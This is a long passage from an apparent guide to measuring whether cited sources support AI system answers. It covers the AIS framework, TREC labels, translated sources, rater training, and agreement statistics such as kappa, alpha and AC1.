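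If raters open a live link instead of a saved copy, a correction to a news article could leave a previously supported statement unsupported. Two raters could then disagree simply because they opened the link on different days. A saved copy doesn't show whether the link still works for users, so an evaluator who cares about that should test the link separately.

When a page won't open, the rater should choose a label such as "could not check" instead of "not supported". The right follow-up depends on the reason:

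- **Paywall:** The evaluator can buy access or get the text from a library to find out whether the source supports the statement. The citation may still be useless to a reader who can't get past the paywall, so it makes sense to report access as a separate result.
- **Changed page:** An archived version from around the date of the answer is the best substitute for a missing copy. If the evaluator can't find one, the current page shows only whether the statement has support now.
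- **Missing page:** The site may have removed the page, or the page may never have existed. The second possibility is a serious one when a model writes addresses from memory. An archived copy would show that the page was once real, but the lack of one wouldn't prove that the model invented it.

Replacing a missing cited page with a similar one from a new search changes the question from whether the citation was good to whether any support exists. The evaluator can do this, but should keep these results separate from those for the cited pages.

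Leaving out the pages that raters couldn't check can also inflate a system's support rate. Suppose raters find that 60 of 100 citations support their statements and 25 do not, and can't open the other 15. Dropping those 15 gives a support rate of 71%, but the true rate could be from 60% to 75%. Publishing the number of unopened pages lets readers work out that range.

### Sources in another language

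A rater may be able to open a source but not read it. Muller and colleagues had to deal with this because CORA answered questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu, using passages that were mostly in English or the language of the question. They arranged the rating in two ways, using Google Translate for both:

- **In-language:** Raters who spoke the language of the question saw the question, answer and passage in that language. Google Translate supplied the passages that CORA had found in other languages.
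- **In-English:** English-speaking raters saw everything in English, including a translated question and answer.

Three raters judged each combination of question, answer and passage, and the majority decided the label. The table shows how often individual ratings matched the majority and how often the two arrangements led to different labels.

| Language | Agreement with majority, in-language | Agreement with majority, in-English | Different labels, all passages | Different labels, passages translated from English |
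|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 91.9% | 87.9% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| Finnish | 91.0% | 92.2% | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| Japanese | 86.0% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| Russian | 90.1% | 94.9% | 7.5% | 11.7% |
| Telugu | 90.3% | 98.4% | 4.1% | 1.7% |

The Telugu agreement figures need caution because the paper's text describes agreement as eight points higher in the in-language arrangement, but its table shows the reverse.

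Labels for passages translated from English differed more than average only in Russian, and when the researchers reviewed the data by hand, they found no disagreement caused by a translation error. Some of the differences probably reflect ordinary variation between raters. However, the study doesn't prove that translation is harmless, because the in-English raters always worked from a translated question and answer, so there was no untranslated version to compare with. Translation could still plausibly change a label by garbling the one phrase that supports the answer.

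Raters' background knowledge may also affect their judgments. One question, in English, asked how many countries are in the United States, and CORA answered "50". The passage described the United States as a country composed of 50 states. English-speaking raters accepted the passage as support, while Telugu-speaking raters rejected the translated version. Muller and colleagues suggest that the English speakers read the question loosely because they were familiar with the United States. The Telugu speakers' judgment is defensible on a literal reading, because the passage doesn't say that the states are countries.

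Muller and colleagues used the in-language labels as their reference because the raters who gave them saw what a user would see. In-language rating is a good default when raters are available. In-English rating is easier to staff and suits projects whose sources are mostly in English. In either case, a bilingual reader should compare a sample of the translations with the originals, particularly where the rater answered "not supported".

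Leaving out foreign-language sources would have made little difference to CORA's results, because English passages were the only support for few of its answers, from 0.3% in Telugu to 4.0% in Finnish. If a system relied more on English sources, leaving them out would make more of its correctly cited answers look unsupported.

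## Divide the answer and word the question

Once there is a source, an evaluator has to decide how much of the answer a rater judges at a time, what question to ask and which labels to offer. These choices can change the result even when the answer and source stay the same.

### The AIS definition

AIS has the most detailed definition of support among the schemes described here. A sentence from an AI system is attributable if it meets four conditions:

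1. The system supplies a source along with the sentence.
2. The sentence is *interpretable*, so a reader can tell what it means from the sentence and the conversation before it.
3. Its explicature is a standalone proposition. An *explicature* is a rewording that keeps the sentence's meaning but makes sense without the conversation. A *standalone proposition* is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only when someone wrote it.
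4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to the source, [explicature]".

In the George Harrison conversation, the system answered "he was 25 years old". Nobody could check those words alone, because they don't identify "he". Rashkin and colleagues don't count "George Harrison was 25 years old" as standalone either, because it leaves out when he was 25. The explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", which can be understood without the conversation. A reader who has the Wikipedia paragraph can put "According to the source" in front of the explicature and agree with the result.

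If the system had answered the same question with "the band was The Beatles", the reply would fail because a reader couldn't tell which band it meant or what that had to do with Harrison's age. "It was 25" would also fail, because "it" doesn't normally refer to a person. If the system had added "Have you heard that album?", the meaning would be clear, but AIS wouldn't apply because a question isn't a proposition.

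Raters should also see the date of any answer that uses words like "ago", "currently" or "last year", because the date can affect whether a source supports the answer. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is a standalone proposition, but a source that dates his death to November 2001 supports it only if the system wrote it after November 2016.

Real raters differ in background and knowledge, so Rashkin and colleagues used the majority verdict of five raters in place of the idealised generic hearer. They also kept the formal terms out of the instructions, describing an explicature as a paraphrase and illustrating it with questions about the soap opera *Days of Our Lives*. For example, if a user asks which network the show is on and the system replies "NBC", the rater should judge the statement that *Days of Our Lives* is on NBC.

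### Ask what the statement means before showing the source

AIS raters work in two stages. They first see the conversation and the answer, without the source, and respond to the question "Is all of the information relayed by the system response interpretable to you?" If they choose "no", they skip the second stage. If they choose "yes", the source appears and they decide whether it fully supports all the information in the answer. Even then, they are instructed to work out what the answer means from the conversation alone.

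The source stays hidden at first because people tend to help make sense of what a speaker says. If raters can see the source, they may use it to work out what an unclear answer means, and then judge their interpretation instead of the answer itself. In an example from the AIS instructions, a user asks how many championships Michael Jordan won and gets the reply "it is the best team in the NBA". A rater who can see an article about the Chicago Bulls could easily decide that "it" means the Bulls and look for support. A user who reads only the reply would still not know what "it" means.

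Rashkin and colleagues report that hiding the source was crucial for getting strict judgments of interpretability. They don't report a test with the source visible from the start, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A summary has no conversation before it, so it has to make sense by itself. A summary that begins "seismologists put the magnitude at 7.9" fails under the instructions because it doesn't identify the earthquake. This can be too strict if users would see more than the raters do. If a product displays each summary under the article's headline, raters should see the headline in the first stage too.

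Raters can also flag an item instead of judging it. The instructions list four reasons:

- part of the item is missing;
- the text is badly garbled;
- the source is too short or vague to show what it is about;
- the judgment requires expert knowledge.

One item in the last group asked about the rate-limiting enzyme of the Krebs cycle, with a table of chemical reactions as the source. Raters still had to judge a technical source if they could understand enough of it. A flag removed the item only for the rater who raised it, so the others could still judge it.

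Evaluators should count flagged and uninterpretable items separately from unsupported ones. Rashkin and colleagues calculated support only among interpretable answers, which made up just 43% of the answers from one small model without task-specific training.

### Whole answer, sentence or single claim

AIS raters judged each summary as a whole, partly because one unsupported detail makes the whole summary unsupported. Rashkin and colleagues also worried that supported parts can combine into something false. For example, a summary might put events in the wrong order or move a pronoun so that it refers to someone else.

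Suppose an article reports that a minister resigned on Monday and that a newspaper published allegations against her on Wednesday. A summary reads, "A newspaper published allegations against the minister. She resigned." The article supports each sentence, but together they suggest that the allegations led to the resignation.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) describes how to produce such texts, called "montage-style lies", on purpose. A language model splits an accurate text into events in chronological order. The researchers shuffle the events, and the model rewrites them as continuous prose. They measure the shuffling as the number of pairs of events in the wrong order, divided by the largest number possible. Four events make six pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives 1/6 and reversing all four gives 1. A rater who checked each event separately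 could find support for every one.

Judging the whole text at once has the opposite weakness, because raters can miss one unsupported sentence among several good ones. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether this had happened in four summarisation datasets with one overall label per summary. They had five language models judge every sentence, then combined each model's verdicts in two ways. Taking the minimum follows the strict rule, so one unsupported sentence makes the score 0. Taking the mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0.67.

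If people had applied the strict rule, their labels should have followed the minimum more closely than the mean. But the labels correlated better with the mean for all five models in two of the datasets, and for three of the five in the other two. Some of the differences were small. The comparison also depends on the models' accuracy, because one false alarm affects the minimum more than the mean. Zhang and colleagues compared the models with human labels for 492 sentences and concluded that the models were accurate enough.

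Their manual review is more direct evidence. In the dataset where the problem was most common, 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained at least one sentence that all five models rejected. In the other three datasets, the share was between 2% and 14%. An annotator reviewed 28 of the rejected sentences from the first dataset and found that 22 were unsupported. But the datasets used different annotation procedures, so the results don't show how often raters would miss errors if they were clearly told to reject a summary for a single error.

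*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared overall ratings with judgments of smaller units. Freelancers assessed 120 summaries, each about 200 words long, of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. In one version, three people rated each summary as a whole, on a scale of 1 to 100 for stories and 1 to 5 for papers. In the other, three people labelled each clause "yes" or "no", and the summary's score was the share of clauses labelled "yes". On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters' scores averaged 14.0 for whole summaries and 7.8 for clauses. For the stories alone, the averages were 18.5 and 6.8.

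Some of that improvement is arithmetic, because a score based on many clauses barely changes when a rater misjudges one of them. Raters can therefore give similar scores while disagreeing about particular clauses. Different raters also judged the story summaries in the two versions, and only those judging clauses are described as having had likely evidence highlighted in the source. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, and the main advantage of judging clauses is that it shows where the errors are.

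To save time, Krishna and colleagues also tested scoring only a random half of the clauses. These scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.89, but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%. Checking half the clauses may be acceptable for comparing systems whose summaries contain many errors, but it is a poor way to find rare errors, because a rater has only a 50% chance of seeing a single wrong clause.

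Raters also speed up as they get to know a source. In a separate test with planted errors and no highlighting, the median time per clause was 115.6 seconds for the first five clauses of a summary and 41.4 seconds overall. So it makes sense for one rater to judge all the statements that share a source. This would save less time for an answer that cites a different page in every sentence.

The TREC organisers chose the sentence as the unit, which is convenient because systems attach citations to sentences. But an unsupported detail can go unnoticed in a long sentence, as it can in a long summary. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with claims inside sentences, they found the same averaging pattern in both datasets.

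Splitting sentences into single claims avoids this but adds work. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), two annotators edited claims drafted by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They removed phrases such as "The video shows", replaced pronouns with names and gave each claim only the citations that applied to it. This took an average of 35.7 seconds per sentence, plus 48.2 seconds to settle differences, before anyone judged support. Responses contained an average of 25.6 claims.

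Splitting also separates claims from the words that explain them. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) addresses this with a second step, *decontextualisation*, which adds the missing names and details so that each claim makes sense by itself. The result resembles an explicature. Whoever adds the details shouldn't look at the source, because they may use it to repair an unclear claim, which the first AIS stage is meant to prevent.

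Automatic splitting can produce claims that aren't worth checking, such as "2025 is a date". According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), incoherent claims add little and redundant ones add work. Some sentences contain nothing to check. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), annotators sorted sentences by whether they contained a factual claim.

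For most projects, the sentence is a good default unit. An evaluator can split sentences that contain several separate facts and leave the rest whole. After judging the last sentence, the rater should reread the whole answer and say whether its parts together give a false impression. Raters would catch the minister's resignation only through this final question.

Counting unsupported sentences or claims gives every error the same weight, so a wrong dose counts as much as a wrong publication month. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their equal weighting. If some errors are much more serious than others, raters can mark the most important statements before they see the source.

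### Choose the labels

AIS uses the simplest labels, "yes" and "no". The TREC raters chose among full, partial and no support. Other schemes separate statements the source contradicts from statements it doesn't address. The claim verification dataset FEVER, for instance, uses "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info".

An example from the AIS instructions shows the difference. A user asks who has won the most awards for best player in basketball's All-Star Game. The system names six players and states that each has won four times. According to the source, Bob Pettit and Kobe Bryant have won four times and the other four have won three times each.

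A second AIS example has a different kind of error. The system states that the New York subway opened in "late 1904", but the source gives only the year.

| Labels available | All-Star awards | New York subway |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no | No | No |
| Full, partial, no support | Partial support | Partial support |
| Supported, contradicted, not addressed | Contradicted | Not addressed |
| The same three, claim by claim | Two supported, four contradicted | "1904" supported, "late" not addressed |

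The first row gives the official AIS labels, and the other rows apply the definitions from the other schemes. The labels in the third row are based on the assumption that one contradiction makes the whole sentence count as contradicted. The first two sets of labels don't distinguish between the two statements, although the first is contradicted by its source and the second may well be right.

Yes/no labels are enough if an evaluator only needs to know whether every detail has support. They are quick to explain, and raters don't have to decide how much support counts as partial. But a long sentence with one unsupported adjective gets the same "no" as a sentence on a subject the source doesn't cover.

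Partial support makes that distinction, but it applies both to a sentence with nine of its ten details supported and to a sentence with only one supported. Thakur and colleagues found that human raters and GPT-4o disagreed mainly around this label. For example, one sentence stated that Taylor Swift's understanding of relationships evolved as she matured, making her "less naive and more discerning". The cited passage quotes someone who calls her "way less naive", but the printed extract doesn't mention her being more discerning. The human rater chose "No Support" and GPT-4o chose "Partial Support". GPT-4o was right by TREC's definition, because the passage supports one part of the sentence.

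The TREC labels have no clear place for contradictions. If a system stated that the subway opened in 1940, the page giving 1904 would contradict it. But Upadhyay and colleagues define "No Support" as a passage that is "completely irrelevant", and this page is about the right subject. A rater would probably choose "No Support" anyway, and the error would be counted with the irrelevant citations. Krishna and colleagues also used a single definition of factual error for both cases, covering anything that contradicts the source and anything the source doesn't state, strongly imply or entail.

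In 2024, the definition of "No Support" given to human raters included the phrase "completely irrelevant". GPT-4o's definition was broader because it didn't mention relevance, yet the human raters used the label almost twice as often on the same items. They evidently didn't take "completely irrelevant" literally, and some also overlooked supporting text. Labels are hard to interpret when raters don't follow the definition, so "the source supports no part of the statement" would be better wording.

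An evaluator can get all of this information by asking raters whether the source supports all, some or none of the statement, and then whether the source contradicts any part of it. For the All-Star example, the answers are "some" and "yes", and for the subway example they are "some" and "no". The evaluator can still get a yes/no result by counting only "all" as "yes". The second question is unnecessary when the answer to the first is "all", unless the source contradicts itself.

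TREC automatically counts sentences without a citation as "No Support". Recording them as "no source" is better because no rater has compared them with anything.

### Set rules for the hard cases

Even with clear labels, raters need to know how much reasoning they may do. AIS allows a statement to follow from several parts of a source, including by arithmetic. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the system states that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes.

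The sum is correct, but the rater also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. The source specifies the theatrical edition only for the first film, so the rater has to assume that the other two figures are also for theatrical editions. Rashkin and colleagues present this as a difficult case and don't give it a label.

Evaluators can accept a calculation if the source contains every number it needs, and have the rater write the calculation down. Under that rule, 558 minutes would pass if the evaluator treats the list of films as common knowledge. If the source left out the figure for the third film, the total would fail, even if the rater knew that figure. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* treats each calculation as a separate claim, so a system that uses the right numbers but adds them up wrongly still gets credit for the numbers.

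Background knowledge is harder to limit, because nobody can read without it. Even to conclude that "his debut solo album" in the Harrison paragraph was Harrison's, a reader relies on knowing that George is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums. Raters can use such knowledge to understand the words, but they shouldn't add facts about the subject.

It isn't always obvious which kind of knowledge a rater is using. In one AIS example, a summary of an article about Saracens, an English rugby club, calls the team "the Sarries". The instructions count this as unsupported because the article doesn't use that name. A rugby fan might not notice the problem, because "the Sarries" is the club's usual nickname. An evaluator can decide to accept common nicknames, but should write the rule down so that all raters apply it in the same way.

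Raters may also supply a missing fact from memory without noticing. A TREC answer stated that Taylor Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after breaking up with Conor Kennedy. The human rater chose "Full Support", although the passage, as printed, mentions Kennedy but not Styles. Thakur and colleagues count this as a mistake and suspect that raters make such mistakes by relying on what they already know. Asking raters to mark the supporting words in the source would make it harder to fill in facts from memory by accident.

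Incomplete names caused similar trouble. In one AIS item, the system named a charity fund that John Mayer created in 2002, and the source described how "mayer" created it. The raters accepted the source, but two of the paper's authors, acting as experts, rejected it because it might have been about another Mayer. In another item, the answer was about an award to Ann Veneman, but the source referred only to "she" and "veneman", and three of the five raters rejected it.

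When a user asked about the Hero Golf Challenge and the source described only "the event", raters were instead instructed to flag the item because the source was too vague. So the same problem can lead to acceptance, rejection or a flag, and each affects the results differently. Rejecting an item lowers the system's support rate, while flagging it leaves it out of the calculation.

The missing name is often in the page's title or an earlier paragraph. Showing the title, as TREC does, would probably settle the Mayer and Veneman items. If the rater is still unsure of the identity after seeing the title and surrounding text, "could not judge" is a better label than "not supported", because the problem may be with the extract rather than the citation.

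A statement can also mislead even when every word has some basis in the source. *RCMN* (2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one that the evidence and context justify, whether or not its individual statements are true. It describes how a message can create that gap, either by putting genuine content in the wrong context, such as a different time or place, or by encouraging a conclusion that the evidence doesn't justify.

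For instance, a source might report that a drug shrank tumours in 12 mice. "The drug shrank tumours" leaves out the mice, so most readers would assume the patients were human. "The drug shrank tumours in mice, offering hope to cancer patients" mentions the mice but adds a prediction that the source may not make.

AIS treats misleading wording, missing context that matters and small changes of detail as reasons to answer "no". It also borrows a test from the ethics handbook of NPR, the US public broadcaster, and has raters consider whether the source would agree with the interpretation. Raters can imagine that they wrote the source and ask whether the statement represents it fairly. An author who tested the drug on mice would probably object to the first version.

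This test could make raters too strict, since every summary leaves something out. A rater should reject a statement for an omission only if they can name the missing fact and explain how it would change a reader's understanding.

### A model instruction

The instructions below apply these rules to judging one sentence at a time. They are untested, so a team should try them on a small set of items and revise any rule that raters interpret in different ways.

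Raters decide whether a source supports each sentence in an AI system's answer. They ignore whether the sentence is useful, well written or true, and judge by the source even if they know it is wrong. They first read the conversation, the answer so far and the highlighted sentence without the source, and reword the sentence in their heads so that someone who hasn't seen the conversation would understand it. They then answer "Can you tell what the sentence claims?" If the sentence is unclear, they write down which words are unclear and go to the next one. They also move on if it makes no factual claim, as with questions, greetings and instructions, after recording that. Otherwise, they put "According to the source" in front of their rewording and check every detail against the source, keeping the meaning they chose even if the source suggests another. They answer "How much of the sentence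 does the source support?" with "all", "some", "none" or "could not judge". For "all", they mark the supporting words in the source, and for "some", the unsupported details in the sentence. They choose "could not judge", and give the reason, if the source won't open, is unreadable, is too technical for them or doesn't make clear who or what it is about. After "some" or "none", they also answer "Does the source contradict any part of the sentence?" If it does, they mark the conflicting words in both texts; "no" means the source just doesn't mention the unsupported details. After the last sentence, they reread the whole answer once and answer "Do the sentences together suggest anything that the sources don't support?" They check the order of events, causes and who each pronoun refers to, and explain any problem in one sentence. Throughout, raters accept a calculation if the source contains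 every number it needs, and write the calculation down. They use background knowledge to understand the words, but not to add a missing fact about the subject. They accept a surname, pronoun or nickname if the title or surrounding text makes clear who it is. If the source gives a year and the sentence gives a month, the source doesn't support the month. If the sentence leaves out a fact that would change how a reader understands it, they choose "some" and name the fact.

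The instructions need worked examples because raters who agree with a rule may still apply it differently. The AIS instructions include a short justification with each example, so raters can see why a label applies. The All-Star, subway and mouse examples would cover a contradiction, an extra detail and missing context. For a project about medicine or law, the evaluator should add examples from that field, particularly of the background knowledge raters may use.

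## Train raters and measure their agreement

Two people can apply the same instructions differently, so raters need training and a check on whether it worked. Rashkin and colleagues did both for AIS. Their raters were nine full-time paid staff in Hyderabad, India, with a project manager. All nine were native speakers of Indian English, and none had a background in linguistics.

### How the AIS raters learned the task

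Training started with a pilot of 50 to 100 items, in which raters had to explain every rating in writing. The researchers read the explanations to find common errors, told the raters about them and revised the instructions to stress those points. The explanations helped because they can show when a rater has chosen the right label for the wrong reason. For example, a Beatles fan who remembers George Harrison's age gives the same "yes" as a rater who works it out from the source, but will wrongly say "yes" when the source leaves out his date of birth.

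Raters stopped writing explanations once the real labelling began. The researchers still inspected some of the ratings and gave feedback, while the raters collected cases they found hard to judge. The researchers ruled on these cases and added the recurring ones to the instructions. They also had to set rules about names, such as whether a place name can stand alone if no other well-known place shares it. When a rule changes during a project, the evaluator should recheck the earlier items it affects, or the labels will follow two different rules.

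The raters learned to judge conversational answers first, then summaries and descriptions of tables. A project lead from their own team audited a sample of their work and approved 99% of the judgments on conversational answers, 98% on summaries and 96% on tables. The lead checked 26% of the table judgments but only 4% and 7% of the others. Rashkin and colleagues consider the table figure the most representative, because quality looked lower where the sample was larger. The approval rate for summaries rose from 67% in the first batch to 100% in the fourth, but the first figure comes from only five or six judgments.

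An audit like this shows whether each rater follows the team's usual reading of the instructions. It can miss a misunderstanding that the whole team shares, because the lead probably shares it too.

### What five ratings cost

The table gives the average time per rating at each stage, and the total time for each item's five ratings at the final speed.

| Material | Pilot, with explanations | Start of labelling | End of labelling | Five ratings |
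|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational answers | 375 seconds | 137 seconds | 73 seconds | 6.1 minutes |
| Summaries | 687 seconds | 308 seconds | 264 seconds | 22.0 minutes |
| Table descriptions | 325 seconds | 238 seconds | 194 seconds | 16.2 minutes |

Raters took less time after the pilot mostly because they no longer typed explanations. The later drop in rating time is better evidence that practice made them faster. It was 46% for conversational answers but only 14% for summaries. Raters had much less practice with summaries, so they might have become faster with more. But they also had to read a whole news article for each summary, however practiced they were.

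At the final speeds, 200 conversational answers would take about 20 hours of rater time and 200 summaries about 73 hours. A full support judgment probably takes longer than these averages suggest, because raters skipped the source whenever they found an answer uninterpretable.

Evaluators can save time by using two raters and adding a third only when the first two disagree. Pairs of AIS raters gave the same support label to 89% of conversational answers in one dataset, so this method would take about 2.1 ratings per answer instead of five, or 2.6 minutes instead of 6.1. But evaluators could no longer distinguish items on which all five raters agree from those that split three to two, which Rashkin and colleagues suggest may be worth analysing separately. They would also miss mistakes that both raters make, because no third rater would check those answers.

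### Agreement with experts

Raters who agree with each other may still disagree with the people who wrote the instructions. To check this, two of the paper's authors acted as experts and rated 50 summaries and 50 conversational answers. They worked separately, then discussed their ratings until they agreed, and they could mark either label as acceptable. The table shows agreement on whether the source supported the text.

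| Material | Raters with each other: same label | Raters with each other: alpha | Raters with experts: same label | Raters with experts: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 89% | 0.69 | 86% | 0.61 |
| Conversational answers (QReCC dataset) | 89% | 0.76 | 78% | 0.54 |
| Conversational answers (Wizard of Wikipedia dataset) | 88% | 0.79 | – | – |
| Table descriptions | 92% | 0.74 | – | – |

*Krippendorff's alpha* measures agreement between raters, corrected for chance. We calculate it by dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement we would expect if the same labels were assigned to items at random, then subtracting the result from 1. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance.

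The first two rows show why correcting for chance matters. Raters disagreed 11% of the time on both summaries and QReCC answers, but alpha was lower for summaries. Raters found about 85% of the interpretable summaries supported, compared with about 70% of the interpretable QReCC answers, and two raters who answer "yes" to nearly everything will often agree by chance. The published figures imply that chance would produce disagreement on about 35% of summaries and 46% of QReCC answers, so 11% disagreement is a smaller improvement over chance for summaries.

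Agreement with the experts was lower on both tasks. Most disagreements involved a vague source or a vague answer, and in those cases the raters tended to be lenient and the experts critical. The John Mayer charity fund was one such case. In another, an answer said that John Adams began reading law in 1756, but the source said only that "adams" studied law, and it also mentioned Abigail Adams.

The gap was wider on interpretability. The raters accepted a summary in which "dr russell says that anyone can improve their tasting skills in four hours". The experts rejected it, presumably because it never identifies what people would be tasting. On this question, alpha between raters and experts was −0.04 for summaries, so they agreed no more than chance would predict. The team had approved 98% of its work on summaries in its own audit, which shows that an internal audit can miss a misreading the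 team shares. Rashkin and colleagues were willing to tolerate some leniency here because the question only filters items before the support judgment.

The comparison with experts covers only 50 items per task, and it uses individual ratings, so it doesn't show how often the majority of five raters would match the experts. The experts had helped write the framework and had time to discuss each case, but they could still be wrong.

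Adding raters reduces random mistakes in the majority verdict, but not mistakes caused by a bias they share. Individual raters matched the experts on 78% of QReCC answers, so if the experts were always right, one rater would be wrong 22% of the time. The majority of five such raters would be wrong only about 7% of the time if they made mistakes independently, but still 22% of the time if all five were lenient about the same vague answers.

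An evaluator should have experts label a sample of the statements that raters judged, then count the disagreements in each direction. If raters say "yes" where experts say "no" much more often than the reverse, the system's measured support rate is too high. This bias may cancel when comparing two systems, but only if both write equally clearly. Otherwise, lenient raters will favour the vaguer system.

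### When near-perfect agreement gives a kappa of zero

Chance-corrected agreement can look alarmingly low when almost every statement is supported. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic judge from a software package for the R programming language, and also measured how well two human raters agreed. In one test, the raters decided whether passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* supported each of 30 statements. One rater called all 30 supported, and the other rejected one.

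They agreed on 29 of the 30 statements, or 96.7%. To correct this for chance, Rehman and colleagues used *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The calculation has three steps:

1. The chance that both call a statement supported is 30/30 × 29/30 = 0.967.
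2. The chance that both call it unsupported is 0/30 × 1/30 = 0, so pₑ = 0.967.
3. Since pₒ is also 0.967, κ = (0.967 − 0.967) / (1 − 0.967) = 0.

Kappa is 0 whenever one rater uses only one label and the other uses both. Krippendorff's alpha is also 0 for these ratings. If both raters had accepted all 30 statements, kappa would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero.

*Gwet's AC1* estimates chance agreement differently. It averages the two raters' frequencies for each label, which gives 59/60 for "supported" and 1/60 for "unsupported". With two labels, chance agreement is twice the product of these averages, or 0.033. AC1 is then (0.967 − 0.033) / (1 − 0.033), or 0.966.

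The next table compares the real case with two invented ones. The raters agree on 29 of 30 statements each time.

| Statements rejected by each rater | Rejected by both, out of those rejected by either | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (real case) | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 14 and 15 | 14 of 15 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

If the raters agreed on rejecting one more statement, kappa would rise from 0 to 0.65, though raw agreement would stay the same. A kappa based on one or two rejections is therefore too unstable to show whether raters judge well.

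However, kappa should still be reported alongside AC1. On 175 statements from AI answers about a UNESCO policy brief, the automatic judge and the human raters gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. AC1 was 0.93, but kappa was −0.01. The judge and the raters each rejected some statements, but seldom the same ones. The two raters had a kappa of 0.62 with each other. Anyone who saw only AC1 might conclude that the judge could replace the raters, even though it missed most of the problems they found.

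The same difficulty arises with longer rating scales. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) studied an AI search system that serves users of the Danish National Encyclopedia. Three raters scored 100 responses from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, meaning how far the retrieved sources supported the claims. The mean score was 4.78 and alpha was 0.01. For answer relevance, the mean was 4.18 and alpha was 0.50.

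Hussain and Nielbo reasonably attribute the low alpha to the lack of variation in the scores. But they are wrong that even perfectly consistent raters would get an alpha near zero if almost every item received the same score. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1 if the scores vary at all, and an undefined value if they don't. An alpha of 0.01 means that when one rater marked a response down, the others were hardly more likely than chance to do the same.

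The raters' average scores nevertheless correlated at 0.59 with an automatic judge's scores, so the raters' scores were probably not mostly noise. Perhaps the raters ranked the responses similarly but used the scale differently. A rater who regularly gives a 4 where the others give a 5 lowers alpha without changing the ranking. Comparing each rater's average score would show whether this had happened.

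### What to report

No single number describes agreement well when unsupported statements are rare. A report on support labels should include:

- a table of how often each combination of labels occurred, so that readers can calculate any measure they want;
- the raw agreement, with kappa or alpha and its confidence interval;
- the number of statements that either rater rejected and how many of them both rejected;
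- the agreement between raters and experts, with the direction of the disagreements.

AC1 can supplement kappa but not replace it. If a report had given these figures for the Danish system, readers could have seen whether the alpha of 0.01 came from 3 or 30 marked-down responses.

The sample used to measure agreement also needs enough unsupported statements. If 5% of a system's statements lack support, a random sample of 100 will contain about five, which is too few to test the raters. An evaluator can add statements that are likely to be unsupported, or create seeded mismatches by swapping the correct source for one that doesn't support the statement. The resulting kappa would describe the mixed sample, so it needs to be reported separately from agreement on the system's ordinary output.

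### Agreement on support and on truth

One argument for support judgments is that people should find it easier to agree on what a text says than on what is true. The best figures on this come from *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), in which 18 medical experts evaluated AI answers to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Nine experts assessed the retrieved passages and the other nine assessed the answers. Two experts labelled each item in the samples below.

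| Question | Experts | Items | Alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage support a key statement from the reference answer? | Passage group | 1,280 | 0.757 (0.638–0.852) |
| Does the AI's answer cover a key statement from the reference answer? | Answer group | 328 | 0.742 (0.666–0.812) |
| Is a statement in the AI's answer true? | Answer group | 972 | 0.512 (0.372–0.636) |

Alpha was clearly higher for passage support than for truth, but the two tasks also used different experts and different statements. The researchers also merged partial support with full support before calculating alpha, which removed a distinction that raters often find hard to make.

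The middle row makes the comparison fairer because the same nine experts judged both coverage and truth. They agreed much more when they compared the AI's answer with a reference statement than when they judged whether its statements were true, so the gap doesn't come only from the difference between the two groups. Some of it could still come from the merged labels, which the coverage figure also uses, or from how common each label was. At least 85% of the cited statements were true in every category reported, so false ones were fairly rare.

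Kim, Sohn and colleagues suggest that clinicians' judgments of truth varied with their knowledge and experience. Experts could accept a statement if it matched the reference answer, or if their own expertise or an authoritative medical source supported it, so two careful doctors could easily disagree.

These results make it plausible that raters agree more easily on support than on truth, but they don't show that support labels are more accurate. The passage task also differs from checking an AI system's citations, because its statements came from reference answers. To test the difference in agreement directly, researchers could randomly assign raters from one pool to judge either the support or the truth of the same AI statements.

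Each expert in this study judged all four AI systems' answers to a question, which is a practice worth copying. A strict expert was then strict with every system, so comparisons between systems stay fair even when agreement between experts is only moderate.

### People and GPT-4o at TREC 2024

An AI model can label support far more cheaply than people can, so evaluators want to know how often its labels match people's. In the largest such comparison described here, from TREC 2024, Thakur and colleagues compared labels from NIST's trained raters with GPT-4o's for answers from 45 submissions on 36 topics.

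On 22 topics, raters worked from scratch. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could keep or change it, a method called *post-editing*. Raters and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of the 6,742 items judged from scratch and 72% of the 4,165 post-edited items. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.33 from scratch and 0.57 with post-editing when calculated from the published label counts.

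The next table, calculated from the same counts, shows how often GPT-4o gave the same label as the rater.

| Rater's label | GPT-4o matched, from scratch | GPT-4o matched, post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 74% | 86% |
| Partial support | 49% | 72% |
| No support | 40% | 52% |

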